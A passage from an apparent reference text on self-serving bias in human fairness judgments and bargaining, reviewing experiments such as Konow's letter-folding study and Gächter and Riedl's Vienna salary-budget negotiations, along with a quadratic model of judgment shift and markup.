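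A link of this kind doesn't prove that the bias causes the failure, because a stubborn person might both overrate their own case and refuse to give way. The 1995 experiment addressed this problem by varying when participants learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file and giving their two estimates, while others learned it after giving their estimates, just before negotiating.

Konow reports that participants who learned their role late were significantly more likely to settle, and settled sooner. They were also more likely to agree with the other side about the judge's award and about a fair settlement. The groups differed in whether participants knew their side while they were reading and judging. Because the researchers decided who learned what and when, stubbornness can't explain the results. Neither can a simple wish for more money, since everyone knew their role by the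 time they bargained and had the same reasons to haggle. Autor notes that when participants learned their role no longer seems to matter once the analysis accounts for the gap between the two sides' estimates, as one would expect if the timing affected settlement through those estimates.

However, the late group differed in two ways, because they both read the file and wrote down a neutral estimate before learning their side. The design assumed that people find it easier to read a file in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate afterwards. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise trace the bias to selective evaluation of information. But Paese and Yonker (2001), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Egocentric Fairness Judgments in Negotiation*, argued that the existing experiments could not show how much of the bias came from selective reading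 of the background. To find out, they varied when negotiators in a wage dispute learned their role.

It is also hard to tell how much of the damage comes from views about fairness and how much from forecasts of the award. If both sides care only about their expected payoff, they can settle as long as the plaintiff's forecast exceeds the defendant's by less than the fees they can still save. Those fees are $50,000 at the first bid, $40,000 at the second, and nothing by the last. In *Creating Convergence*, which used the same case, forecasts differed by an average of $41,800 in pairs who failed to settle and $6,562 in pairs who settled. A pair with a gap of $41,800 has room for a deal at the first bid but not afterwards. Biased forecasts could therefore produce an impasse between two people who don't care about fairness, or between two who share a fairness norm but disagree about what the evidence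 supports.

Babcock and colleagues used that experiment to test a remedy on 49 pairs of MBA students, all of whom knew their role before they read the file. They asked some pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before estimating the award. Of these 23 pairs, 1 failed to settle, compared with 9 of the other 26, and the average gap between forecasts was $4,676 instead of $21,783. The instructions also told participants that plaintiffs often receive less than they expect and that defendants often pay more, which strongly hinted at which way to revise a forecast. In another experiment, in which students played the lawyers, a similar prompt reduced the bias in forecasts but not in judgments of fairness. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponent and thought themselves immune.

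Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlement was again less likely when participants knew their role before reading, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. When they compared the original effect with no effect in a Bayesian analysis, the new data favoured no effect. They still call the replication successful, which seems generous. The effect was in the same direction, but anyone planning a new experiment should expect it to be small. Hippel and Hoeppner also found that participants' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of role on settlement.

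Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely control when people learn which side they are on. Babcock and Loewenstein review a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, in which each side named the districts it considered comparable to its own. The choices were self-serving, and strikes were more common where the salaries on the two lists were further apart. Autor cautions that the lists may have been strategic statements and that some third factor may have caused both the differences between the lists and the strikes.

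In *Behind the veil of ignorance*, Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues (2011) asked students in the United States and China how to share the costs of slowing climate change. Both groups were biased toward their own country. Because people can't forget their nationality, the researchers compared these judgments with answers to a version that hid what the problem was and who the parties were.

### A fairness ideal that can move

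The formula of Cappelen, Hole and colleagues in the previous section treats each person's fairness ideal as fixed, so anything a person asks for beyond it counts as markup. In Konow's model, the ideal can change. The model draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel an unpleasant tension when their actions and beliefs conflict, and can relieve it by acting differently or changing their beliefs.

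Halko and Miettinen (2016), in *From ideals to deals*, give the model a simple quadratic form. A stakeholder who can divide the money alone chooses two things, a share *y* to take and a belief *f* about the share that is fair. The impartial view of that share is *n*. The stakeholder maximises

(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)*y* − (*a*/2)(*y* − *f*)² − (*b*/2)(*f* − *n*)².

The first term is the value of the money. The second is the discomfort of taking more than one believes is fair, with weight *a*. The third is the burden of holding a belief that differs from the impartial view, with weight *b*. Konow describes this burden as the effort of finding arguments and some displeasure at one's own rationalising. Both weights lie between 0 and 1. The discomfort and the burden grow with the square of the distance, so a small departure adds very little to either, and almost everyone makes one.

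At the best *y*, the value of another euro just equals the extra discomfort of taking it, so (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = *a*(*y* − *f*). At the best *f*, the discomfort saved by believing in a slightly larger fair share just equals the extra cost of believing it, so *a*(*y* − *f*) = *b*(*f* − *n*). Together these give

*f* = *n* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/*b*

*y* = *f* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/*a*.

The amount added to *n* in the first line is the judgment shift, and the amount added to *f* in the second is the markup. A third party has no money at stake, so the first term disappears and *y*, *f* and *n* are all equal.

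Suppose a stakeholder's fair share in the impartial view is €7 out of €12. With *a* = *b* = 0.5, the stakeholder comes to believe €7.50 is fair and takes €8. Two other stakeholders could also take €8 for different reasons.

| *a* (unfairness) | *b* (self-deception) | Impartial share | Called fair | Taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | €7 | €7.50 | €8 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | €7 | €7.80 | €8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | €7 | €7.20 | €8 |

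The stakeholder in the second row strongly dislikes acting unfairly but finds it easy to adjust their beliefs, so they sincerely believe that most of the extra euro is fair. The one in the third row can't easily fool themselves and takes most of it knowing it is unfair. In general, the ratio of the shift to the markup is *a*/*b*.

The simple quadratic form does not reproduce one of Konow's predictions. In his original model, people who are more sensitive to unfairness take less but shift their beliefs further, because they have a greater need for an excuse. In the quadratic form, a higher *a* also reduces the weight on money, so both the shift and the markup shrink.

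### Folding letters

Konow tested the model with 360 students, most of whom folded fundraising letters and put them in envelopes. Each pair of workers earned money for their letters, and either one of the two or a third party who was paid a fixed fee divided it. In one version, every letter earned 50 cents and some people folded more than others. In the other, everyone folded ten letters, but one worker's letters earned up to 75 cents each and the other's as little as 25. Konow told participants that this difference in rates was completely arbitrary.

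When the workers had folded different numbers of letters, third parties gave the first worker, who had folded 49.1% of the letters, an average of 49.4% of the money. Stakeholders had folded an average of 51.6% of the letters and took 64.4% of the money. When only the rates differed, third parties gave the first worker 50.8% and stakeholders took 59.2%.

The third parties' norm was even clearer than these averages suggest. In the first version, only 45.8% of them divided the money exactly in proportion to letters folded. Konow suspected that some avoided this division because it seemed too obvious on a form that already showed what each worker had earned. On a form that showed only the pair's total, 79.2% of a new group chose the proportional division.

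To separate shift from markup, Konow then gave 36 of the stakeholders, all of whom had had the higher rate, an unannounced second task. For a fixed $3, they divided the earnings of two strangers with the same two rates. If their belief about fairness had shifted, they should favour the stranger in their old position even though they had nothing to gain. They gave that stranger 55.8% on average. Those who had taken an unfair share in the first round had kept 73.2% on average and now gave the stranger 59.1%. If the second division reveals what they believed was fair, 9.1 points of their 23.2-point excess over an even split were judgment shift and 14.1 were markup.

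Konow could classify 31 of the 36 according to the model.

| Type | Gave the stranger in their old position | Took for themselves | Share of the 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Half | Half | 45% |
| Selfish | Half | More than half | 16% |
| Self-deceptive | More than half | The same as they gave the stranger | 29% |
| Complex | More than half | More than they gave the stranger | 10% |

Of the 17 who took more than half, 12 showed some shift. On average, the shift made up 57% of each person's excess. One self-deceptive participant, who had been told that the rates were arbitrary, wrote, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason."

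The second division is an imperfect measure of belief. Nine of the 12 who showed a shift gave the stranger exactly the share they had taken themselves. They may have believed that share was fair, or wanted to look consistent to an experimenter who could see both decisions. Konow acknowledges the second possibility, and the data can't rule it out. The method may also understate the shift. Stakeholders could return to a more honest view once the money was no longer at stake. Almost a quarter of those who took an unfair share doubted that the other worker existed, so they could take everything without feeling unfair and then split the strangers' money evenly. Excluding these doubters, the shift made up 71% of the excess.

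Stakeholders with a higher rate gave more to the stranger in their old position, about 4.3 percentage points for every extra 10 cents per letter. This fits the idea that a better excuse makes a belief easier to change, although the shares they took for themselves didn't rise with the rate. The experiment in *Do I Really Want to Know?* gives the model some further support. Choices were in line with Konow's account, and individual behaviour was linked to indirect measures of dissonance.

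### Why some experiments find little bias

Cappelen and colleagues found little or no self-serving bias in their 2007 experiment, or in a 2011 experiment in which they asked some participants to reflect on the moral question before dividing joint earnings. Halko and Miettinen report that, in the 2011 experiment, participants asked to reflect compensated more for differences in what each side had put in. Ubeda (2014), in *The Consistency of Fairness Rules*, had stakeholders make many separate divisions and found that they switched to whichever principle paid them most.

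These results may conflict less than they seem to, because a method that assigns each person one fixed ideal can miss people who switch principles. In the earlier example, one student produced 800 kroner and the other 200. Someone who switches asks for 800 as the high producer, following the libertarian principle, and for 500 as the low producer, following the egalitarian one. A consistent egalitarian with a markup of 100 asks for 600 in either position. A researcher who sees only the demand for 800 could attribute it to a fixed libertarian ideal or to an egalitarian ideal with a markup of 300. To detect switching, the researcher has to observe the same person in both positions.

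Halko and Miettinen suggest that the source of the inequality also matters. When a difference comes from luck, people largely agree that the worse-off side deserves compensation, which leaves less room for bias. When it comes from work, each side can argue about what that work deserves. Konow's stakeholders did exceed their fair share by more when the letters differed (12.8 points) than when only the rates did (9.2 points). But both figures include markup, and Konow gave stakeholders the second task only in the version with arbitrary rates, so the experiment doesn't show whether earned differences produce a larger judgment shift.

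Other evidence also suggests that earned differences are an incomplete explanation. The students in the 2007 experiment earned their income partly through their own investment decisions and had at least three principles to choose from, both of which should have made bias easy. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* casts doubt on the related finding that proposers offer less when they have earned the role than when they got it at random, because three experiments with more than 1,250 participants failed to reproduce it.

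The effect of role on what people call fair may depend more on how open the facts are to interpretation than on whether anyone earned anything. The motorcycle case gave each side 27 pages from which to pick arguments, and Hippel and Hoeppner traced the effect of role to how people weighed those arguments. In *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations*, one bargainer had come out ahead in the past and the other behind. When the first had won at the second's expense, the loser thought compensation was due, the winner disagreed, and the pair were less likely to settle. Their views of fairness were closer when the two histories were independent.

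Halko and Miettinen also point out that several studies of negotiation support the bias, including one by Gächter and Riedl, while Cappelen and colleagues studied people who divided money without negotiating. But Ubeda's participants didn't negotiate either, and they still switched principles.

People can also misjudge their own contribution while holding the same principle. Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, used easy and hard tasks to change how confident people were that they had outperformed others. Pairs then bargained over a surplus that depended on their relative performance. Bargaining failed more than three times as often after the easy task as after the hard one. In the token example, A and B know that they earned 80 and 20, so neither can overestimate their contribution. But they still have four rules to choose from, and if they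 switch as Ubeda's participants did, A will call 80 tokens fair and B will call 50 fair, even if both chose the same division as spectators.

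## Does a fairness judgment predict the demands that follow?

A called 62 tokens fair and demanded 70, a markup of 8 tokens. The markup is uninformative if people bargain without regard to what they called fair, because the two numbers are then unrelated.

### A salary budget that shrank

Gächter and Riedl (2005), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, followed fairness judgments through a negotiation, from the first offer to the settlement. A working paper with the same title, Gächter and Riedl (2003), gives the details.

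Ninety students in Vienna formed 45 anonymous pairs. They played the role of department heads at a firm with a salary budget of 2,490 points, worth about €18, and took a 16-question general-knowledge quiz. In each pair, the winner, who had more right answers, earned a claim to 1,660 points and the loser a claim to 830. Both learned who had won, but not the scores.

Each pair then rolled two dice. On a total of 11 or 12, the firm paid both claims in full. On any other total, the budget fell to 2,050 points, which could not cover both claims. The pair then had 15 minutes to agree on a division, and could make any number of proposals, in any order, and attach messages. The claims were not binding at this stage and both students would get nothing if they failed to agree, so neither had a stronger bargaining position. In earlier experiments with equal positions and no claims, almost every pair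 split the money evenly. Dividing the smaller budget in proportion to the claims would give the winner 66.7%.

Just before the bargaining, the researchers privately asked each student what division a neutral arbitrator would consider fair, a question they adapted from the motorcycle experiment. The students already knew who had won, so their answers measure what they called fair in their own case, which may differ from what they would call fair if they had no stake in the outcome.

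On average, winners said a fair share for the winner was 64.0%, and losers said it was 61.6%. This difference was smaller than Gächter and Riedl had expected and only weakly significant. The most common answer was the proportional split. But the judgments conflicted in 23 of the 45 pairs, where the shares that the winner and loser each called fair for themselves added up to more than the budget.

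### From the first offer to the settlement

Among the 25 losers who made the first offer, the rank correlation between the share they had called fair for the winner and the share they offered was 0.53. (A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match, from −1 for opposite orderings through 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones.) Among the 20 winners who made the first offer, the correlation between what they had called fair and what they asked for was 0.21, which is not statistically significant.

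Most of the winners who opened had called a share close to two thirds fair, so their judgments varied too little to explain much. Both groups are also so small that a difference between 0.53 and 0.21 could easily arise by chance. The results therefore don't establish that losers acted on their judgments and winners didn't.

Pairs who disagreed about fairness took longer to settle. For each pair, Gächter and Riedl subtracted the share that the loser called fair for the winner from the share that the winner called fair for the winner. Pairs with a larger difference tended to bargain longer (correlation 0.48). Pairs with incompatible judgments took 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 seconds for pairs in which the loser would have given the winner more than the winner thought fair. The difference averaged 5.2 percentage points among pairs who settled in the last minute and 0.3 among pairs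 who settled earlier.

Pairs whose fairness judgments differed more also made smaller and later concessions. The researchers measured each concession as a fraction of the gap between the two standing offers. If the winner asks for 70% and the loser offers 50%, a winner who comes down to 60% has closed half the gap. The researchers gave early concessions more weight than late ones, and the resulting index correlated at −0.48 with the difference in judgments.

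Pairs who settled gave the winner 60.5% on average. The winner tended to get more when the winner (a correlation of 0.55) or the loser (0.31) had called a larger share fair for the winner. Seven of the 44 pairs who bargained for real money never agreed.

These correlations would appear if people formed a view of what is fair and then acted on it, but also if they chose a demand first and then judged it fair. A loser who already intends to offer half has a reason to tell the researcher, and perhaps themselves, that half is fair. In Konow's model, people choose a belief and a share together, so the two can move together without either one causing the other. The losers' messages are better evidence of sincerity, because 13 of the 28 that appealed to fairness or entitlement argued for giving more to the better performer, against the sender's own interest.

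### Splitting the gap between two demands

The terms defined at the start of this reference make it possible to divide up the gap between any two demands. Let *n* be the share of the surplus that a party's impartial norm gives to its own role, *s* its judgment shift and *m* its markup. By definition, the party demands *n* + *s* + *m*. Adding the demands of parties 1 and 2 and subtracting a surplus of 100 gives the excess:

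excess = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 100) + (*s*₁ + *s*₂) + (*m*₁ + *m*₂).

The first bracket is the normative disagreement, the second contains the two judgment shifts, and the third contains the two markups. Any of them can be negative.

In the token example, A gave its own position 50 tokens as a spectator, later called 62 fair and demanded 70. Suppose B gave its own position 40 as a spectator, later called 48 fair and demanded 50. Their demands exceed the surplus by 20, which is the sum of the normative disagreement (50 + 40 − 100 = −10), the judgment shifts (12 + 8 = 20) and the markups (8 + 2 = 10). The different norms made this deal easier because each player, as a spectator, gave the other's position more than the other player did.

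In the main Vienna experiment, nobody gave a judgment before learning their role, so the first two brackets merge into the difference between what the two sides called fair. Winners who made first offers had called an average of 66.7% fair for the winner, and they asked for 71.6%. Losers who made first offers had called 61.1% fair for the winner, and they offered 52.4%. Differing judgments account for 5.6 of the 19.2 points between the average offers, and the other 70% or so is markup, with 4.9 points from the winners and 8.7 from the losers.

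These averages compare winners from some pairs with losers from others, since each pair had only one first offer. But Gächter and Riedl also report the gap between the two sides' initial offers within pairs.

| | Gap between initial offers | From differing judgments | Left for markups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs who agreed (37) | 13.7 | 2.0 | 11.7 |
| Pairs who failed (7) | 27.6 | 4.8 | 22.8 |

Pairs who failed to reach a deal had opening offers almost 14 points further apart than other pairs, and markups account for about 11 of those points. The two groups differed significantly in their offers but not in their fairness judgments. With only seven failures, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that hard bargaining contributed more to the failures than conflicting views of fairness did. Opening offers also overstate what people would insist on, because people leave themselves room to concede.

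Karagözoğlu and Riedl (2015), in *Performance Information, Production Uncertainty, and Subjective Entitlements in Bargaining*, ran a larger experiment with 174 pairs in Maastricht. They used a similar quiz and the same question about an arbitrator, but set no claims, so the students had no ready-made ratio. In one version, the size of the surplus depended only on the pair's quiz answers, and both students knew who had done better. Winners called 61.9% fair for the winner, and losers called 53.3% fair. Opening offers gave the winner 69.2% when the winner made them and 47.9% when the loser did. Of this 21.3-point gap, 8.6 points came from differing judgments and roughly 12.7 from students asking for more than they judged fair. The split is approximate because the judgments come from everyone in each role, not just those who opened. Across the versions in which students knew who had done better,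 their judgments again correlated with opening offers, concessions, bargaining time and agreements.

In another version, nobody learned who had done better, and the surplus depended mostly on chance. The students who had done worse, without knowing it, gave the better performer 3.9 points more than the better performers gave themselves. First offers were still 18 points apart, because people on both sides asked for more than half. Without performance information, most pairs ended with an even split. A wide gap between opening offers can therefore come from ordinary haggling between people whose views of fairness are compatible.

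### Why role averages hide normative disagreement

If a coin toss decides who becomes the winner, people whose norms are generous to winners are as likely to lose as to win, so winners and losers have the same impartial norms on average. The first bracket then averages zero, and any gap between what the two groups call fair must come from judgment shifts, apart from chance variation. Individual pairs can still disagree a great deal, but their disagreements cancel out because the winner's norm is the more generous one to winners in only about half of them.

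The quiz that decided the roles in Vienna apparently didn't sort people by their fairness norms. Gächter and Riedl ran a control experiment in which another 22 pairs answered the question about the arbitrator right after reading the instructions, before taking the quiz. The students who went on to win gave the winner 61.8%, and those who went on to lose gave the winner 62.3%. Their judgments were also unrelated to how many questions they later got right.

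Comparing these figures with the main experiment shows roughly how much judgments shifted on average. Winners called 64.0% fair once they knew they had won, a shift of 2.2 points in their own favour. The losers' figure fell 0.7 points, from 62.3% to 61.6%. Neither change is significant.

The differences between individuals were much larger. In the control experiment, the standard deviation of the judgments was about 7 points in each group, so the answers of two randomly paired students would typically differ by 7 or 8 points. A researcher who compared only the averages for winners and losers would miss this variation and might conclude that all the students in Vienna had the same norm.

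### Judging before the quiz

The control experiment also tests whether an impartial norm predicts how a person bargains. The students gave their judgments behind a veil of ignorance, and attitudes to risk could not distort their answers because the answers had no consequences. From the quiz onward, the procedure was the same as in the main experiment.

On average, the two groups bargained alike. In the control group, winners opened by asking for an average of 70.8% and losers by offering 54.3%, and the pairs who settled gave the winner 62.3%. The average settlement was almost identical to the average judgment, but the judgments did not significantly predict any of the bargaining measures for individual students or pairs.

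| Judgment compared with | Main experiment | Control | *p* for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losers' opening offers | 0.53 (25) | 0.00 (10) | 0.17 |
| Winners' opening offers | 0.21 (20) | −0.21 (12) | 0.30 |
| Time to agreement | 0.48 (37) | 0.30 (17) | 0.50 |
| Weighted concessions | −0.48 (44) | −0.10 (22) | 0.13 |
| Agreements, winners' judgments | 0.55 (37) | −0.29 (17) | 0.004 |
| Agreements, losers' judgments | 0.31 (37) | 0.32 (17) | 0.97 |

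The numbers in parentheses are counts of observations. The rows for time and concessions use the difference between the two judgments in a pair. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the true correlations were the same, based on a standard approximate test of the reported correlations.

Gächter and Riedl explain the contrast by commitment. Someone who knows they have won, and says that the winner deserves two thirds, is taking a position in a dispute they are about to enter. They feel bound by it, and a self-serving bias may strengthen that feeling. Someone who gives the same answer before the quiz has nothing at stake and is not committed to it. Once they learn their result, they may reconsider what is fair and then commit to the new view, as the students in the main experiment committed to theirs. Gächter and Riedl draw on Loewenstein's work on how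 poorly people in a "cold" state predict what they will want in a "hot" one.

That may be right, but most of the table doesn't show that anything changed. The control group had only ten losers, so a correlation there had to reach about 0.55 to be significant, even by the researchers' one-sided test. The main experiment's 0.53 would have fallen short. The 95% confidence interval around the control group's 0.00 runs from about −0.63 to 0.63, which includes strong relationships in either direction. The losers' judgments had practically the same correlation with agreements in both experiments, but it was significant in only one because that experiment had 37 agreements and the other had 17.

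The winners' judgments and agreements are the exception, because a change from 0.55 to −0.29 is unlikely to be chance, even with six comparisons in the table. So there is good evidence that winners' judgments predicted settlements better when they already knew they had won, but no comparable evidence for losers, although the commitment explanation should apply to both. Perhaps winning gave students a claim to defend, regardless of what they had thought beforehand, and losing didn't, but the experiment didn't test this.

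The change could have other explanations. The control group answered before the quiz and the main group after it, so the control group judged without having seen the questions and waited longer before bargaining. A student who expected a test of knowledge and got what felt like a lottery could honestly decide that the winner deserved less. In the main experiment, losers were more inclined than winners to agree that the result of such a quiz is random. That difference could also be self-serving, but it concerns a fact about the quiz rather than a principle of fairness.

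The commitment explanation is also hard to reconcile with the averages. Students in the main experiment gave answers with about the same average and spread as the control group's early judgments. If those early judgments had no connection with what the control students would have called fair after the quiz, many winners in that group would have had to lower the share they called fair for themselves while others raised it. Self-interest can explain only the increases. Alternatively, some students may have had no settled view and would have answered differently on another day. A single answer would then be a noisy measure of a person's norm, and the noise would weaken every correlation with it. No student answered the question both before and after the quiz, so the experiment can't separate noise from a change of mind.

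### Spectators who then bargained

In *Money or morality*, Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2019) first asked 72 students in Bochum, as spectators, seven questions about how to divide money between two hypothetical people. The students did not yet know what the rest of the experiment would involve. They then earned money from an IQ-style quiz, a tedious counting task and a coin toss, which stood for talent, effort and luck. In each of five rounds, a student met a new partner, pooled earnings with them and had five minutes to agree on a division. As in Vienna, they bargained freely and got nothing if they failed to agree. One randomly chosen round determined their pay.

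The researchers distinguished four fairness ideals, which differ in the earnings people are considered responsible for. Under each ideal, people keep the earnings they are responsible for and split the rest evenly. Suppose one student earned €12 from counting, €8 from the quiz and €3 from the coin, while the other earned €5, €5 and nothing.

| Ideal | People keep what they earn from | Higher earner | Lower earner |
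|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Nothing | €16.50 | €16.50 |
| Choice egalitarian | Effort | €20.00 | €13.00 |
| Meritocratic | Effort and talent | €21.50 | €11.50 |
| Libertarian | Effort, talent and luck | €23.00 | €10.00 |

As spectators, 44.4% of the students were closest to the meritocratic ideal, 29.2% to the libertarian, 26.4% to the choice egalitarian and none to the egalitarian.

When the same students bargained for themselves, their first offers often matched whichever ideal paid them most. In the example, this is the libertarian ideal for the higher earner and the egalitarian one for the lower earner. Of the 131 first offers where the most profitable ideal differed from the student's own, 51.1% followed the most profitable ideal and 18.3% followed the student's own. Students who had earned more than their partner chose the most profitable ideal 91.8% of the time and their own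 3.3% of the time. Those who had earned less followed the most profitable ideal 6.9% of the time and their own 32.8% of the time, and mostly asked for something between the two.

Luhan and colleagues call this behaviour opportunistic. As with the demand for 800 kroner in the previous section, the counts alone can't show whether students had switched principles or added a markup. For example, a meritocrat in the higher earner's position who thinks €21.50 is fair and adds €1.50 asks for the same €23 as a libertarian. The researchers did not ask the students what they considered fair in their own bargaining.

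The regressions provide better evidence that spectator ideals failed to predict offers. By their own standards, choice egalitarians should have claimed half of what they earned from the quiz, while meritocrats and libertarians should have claimed all of it. Choice egalitarians claimed 89%, meritocrats 86% and libertarians 85%. These estimates use several hundred offers, so sample size is less of a concern than in the Vienna control group, although the offers come from only a few dozen people.

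Noise could again explain part of the result. The students answered two similar questions after the bargaining, and only 34 of the 72 (47%) fell into the same category both times. About 31% would have matched by chance, given how common each category was on each occasion. Some of the changes were probably real, since the share of libertarians rose from 29.2% to 44.4%, perhaps because of what students had experienced or wanted to justify. But a classification that changes for more than half of the students within a two-hour session can't predict much about any of them, even if they answer sincerely.

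Asking the questions doesn't seem to have influenced the bargaining, since behaviour did not differ significantly in a control treatment without the first questionnaire. This is some evidence that researchers can measure spectator norms beforehand without affecting the demands.

The same data show how a measure can predict outcomes across pairs while revealing little about a person's norm. Luhan and colleagues adapted the Nash solution to include each side's fair share, in a similar way to Birkeland and Tungodden. If both sides are equally strong and hold out for all that they consider fair, each gets half the surplus plus half the difference between the two fair shares:

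*x*₁ = *Y*/2 + (*f*₁ − *f*₂)/2.

Here *Y* is the surplus, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are what each side considers fair for itself. Suppose the higher earner in the example considers €23 fair. The lower earner claims €13.25, which is three quarters of their own €10 plus a quarter of the partner's €23, roughly what lower earners claimed in the experiment. Together, the claims exceed the €33 available by €3.25. The formula takes half of this excess from each side, leaving the higher earner about €21.40 and the lower earner about €11.60.

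The model explained 96% of the variation in accepted divisions with self-favouring claims like these, and 94.5% with the ideals from the spectator questionnaire, even though those ideals had almost no connection with people's offers. The amounts that the two students brought to the pool varied widely from pair to pair, and under every ideal the students held, someone who brought more should generally get more. The model can therefore fit the divisions closely without distinguishing meritocrats from libertarians. The self-favouring version also had an advantage because the researchers estimated the lower earners' claims from the offers themselves.

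### When the averages disagree too

In the Vienna control group, the average early judgment and the average settlement were both about 62%. But Gächter and Riedl (2006), in *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, found that impartial judgments can be a poor guide to where a group of bargainers will settle.

The researchers described the same cut, from 2,490 to 2,050 points, to 59 students who took no part in any bargaining. These students had to imagine being one of the two parties, without being told which, and say what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Other students earned the claims in a quiz and bargained for real money. One version had claims of 1,640 and 850 points, and the other had more unequal claims of 1,980 and 510.

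| Claims | Proportional share | Outsiders' average | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,640 and 850 | 65.9% | 65.2% | 57.3% |
| 1,980 and 510 | 79.5% | 75.4% | 58.5% |

Making the claims more lopsided raised the winner's share by about 10 points in the outsiders' judgments and by about 1 point in the agreements. The claims did influence the bargaining somewhat, since every agreement in a control experiment without claims was an even split. But once there was a winner, how much more the winner had earned hardly affected the agreements.

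With the lopsided claims, losers who reached an agreement got an average of about 850 of the 2,050 points, far more than the 510 they would have received if the budget had not been cut. This also violates a condition shared by all the standard rules for such problems, that nobody should get more than their claim.

Gächter and Riedl suggest several reasons why agreements differ from fairness judgments. When both sides get nothing without a deal, an even split is an obvious place to settle. The other side may also hold a different norm, people's views may shift toward their own interest, some people are tougher negotiators than others, and a real negotiation feels different from an imagined one.

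Some of these reasons explain a fall in the average better than others. If winners and losers are equally prone to self-serving judgments and equally tough, their demands move further apart but the midpoint doesn't change. Failed negotiations can't explain much of the fall. Six of the 28 pairs with lopsided claims never agreed, but even if all six had settled on the outsiders' 75.4%, the overall average would have risen only to about 62%. The appeal of an even split does pull the average down, and 9 of the 22 agreements in this version were exactly even.

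A winner in this experiment could have believed that 75% was fair and still asked for only 60%, expecting the loser to hold out for half. The formula would give a markup of −15 points, but this would not necessarily indicate generosity, because a purely selfish winner with the same expectation could have made the same demand.

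## Do people who have arbitrated bargain differently?

*From ideals to deals*, an experiment by Halko and Miettinen, shows that the average markup across a whole group of bargainers can be negative. The participants, 194 students in Finland, arbitrated between others, divided money as stakeholders, and made demands in the Nash demand game. Because they switched roles, the experiment also tests whether having arbitrated changes how people bargain.

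### Twelve euros and four players

Each game had two negotiators and two arbitrators. The negotiators had €12 to share. The rich negotiator had another €6, and the poor negotiator had nothing else. Each negotiator named a demand in whole euros and also said how they would divide the €12 if they alone decided. Each arbitrator proposed a division without seeing the demands, so they could not split the difference between them. A die roll then determined which decision counted. The pair of demands had a one-in-three chance, and each of the four individual divisions had a one-in-six chance.

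Each arbitrator had €6, whatever division they chose. But if the die roll selected the negotiators' demands and these totalled more than €12, all four players ended up with nothing, because the rich negotiator and the arbitrators also lost their €6. Halko and Miettinen wanted anyone who refused an unfair division to end up with exactly as much as everyone else. They acknowledge the drawback that some negotiators may have demanded less to protect the arbitrators' money.

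Arbitrators favoured two divisions. One split the new money evenly, €6 each, leaving the rich negotiator with €12 in total and the poor one with €6. The other gave the poor negotiator €9 and the rich one €3, so both ended up with €9. On average, arbitrators awarded the poor negotiator €6.94.

| First-round averages | Poor negotiator | Rich negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators' award | €6.94 | €5.06 |
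| Taken when deciding alone | €7.43 | €6.87 |
| Demanded | €6.07 | €5.40 |

When negotiators decided alone, the poor took €0.49 more than the arbitrators gave them, and the rich took €1.81 more. In the demand game, the poor asked for €1.36 less than they took alone, and the rich asked for €1.47 less. The poor therefore demanded €0.87 less than arbitrators would have given them, and the two average demands added up to only €11.47.

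The poor negotiators demanded less than the arbitrators' award, but took more than that award when they could do so safely. Their low demands are therefore not evidence that they had a more modest idea of their fair share than the arbitrators did. A demand depends on a person's fairness norm, self-interest and fear of a breakdown in bargaining, and for the poor negotiators the fear outweighed the self-interest.

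Nobody asked the negotiators what they thought was fair, so the €0.87 shortfall combines their judgment shift and their markup. The poor negotiators were poor by chance, so their impartial norms should have averaged about the same as the arbitrators'. If their views of fairness then shifted in their own favour, their average markup was lower than −€0.87.

The rich negotiators' demands are also hard to interpret because they have more to lose if bargaining fails. Suppose that raising a demand from €5 to €6 lowers the chance of agreement from 90% to 80%. A poor negotiator's expected payoff rises from €4.50 to €4.80. A rich negotiator, who also loses a separate €6 if there is no agreement, has a 90% chance of €11 with the lower demand and an 80% chance of €12 with the higher one, so the expected payoff falls from €9.90 to €9.60. If both cared only about money, the poor negotiator would therefore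 ask for €6 and the rich one for €5, and the rich one's lower demand would look like an allowance for the other's poverty.

The Nash solution has the same problem here because it matches the division chosen by arbitrators who wanted to equalise totals. A breakdown costs the pair €18 in all, and the product of their gains is largest when each ends up with €9. A low demand from the rich side could therefore reflect either a norm or a weak bargaining position.

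### Expecting the other side's demand

Two poor negotiators who are sure that the rich one will demand €6 both do best to ask for €6, even if one thinks €9 is fair and the other thinks €6 is. The first then has a markup of −€3 and the second has none. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know what each expects as well as what each thinks is fair.

After the last round, Halko and Miettinen asked participants to guess the choices of a randomly chosen rich negotiator, poor negotiator and arbitrator, and paid €1 for each correct guess. In the first round, rich negotiators demanded about 19 cents less for each extra euro they expected a poor negotiator to demand, and poor negotiators demanded about 11 cents less for each extra euro they expected a rich negotiator to demand. A bargainer who cared only about money and was certain of the other's demand would have demanded a full euro less.

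Demands were more closely related to guesses about people in the same role, rising by 36 cents for each extra euro guessed among the rich and 46 cents among the poor. People may have wanted to do what others did, or assumed that others would act as they had. The guesses came after the bargaining, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations or show that expectations caused anyone's demand.

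*When Do Fair Beliefs Influence Bargaining Behavior?* (Buchan, Croson and Johnson, 2004) also found that average demands fell short of what people called fair. Students in the United States and Japan played an ultimatum game in which a buyer offered a seller part of 1,000 points, while the seller stated the smallest share they would accept. After ten rounds, the sellers said what demand would have been fair. In all four groups of sellers, the average minimum was 59 to 84 points below the average fair demand.

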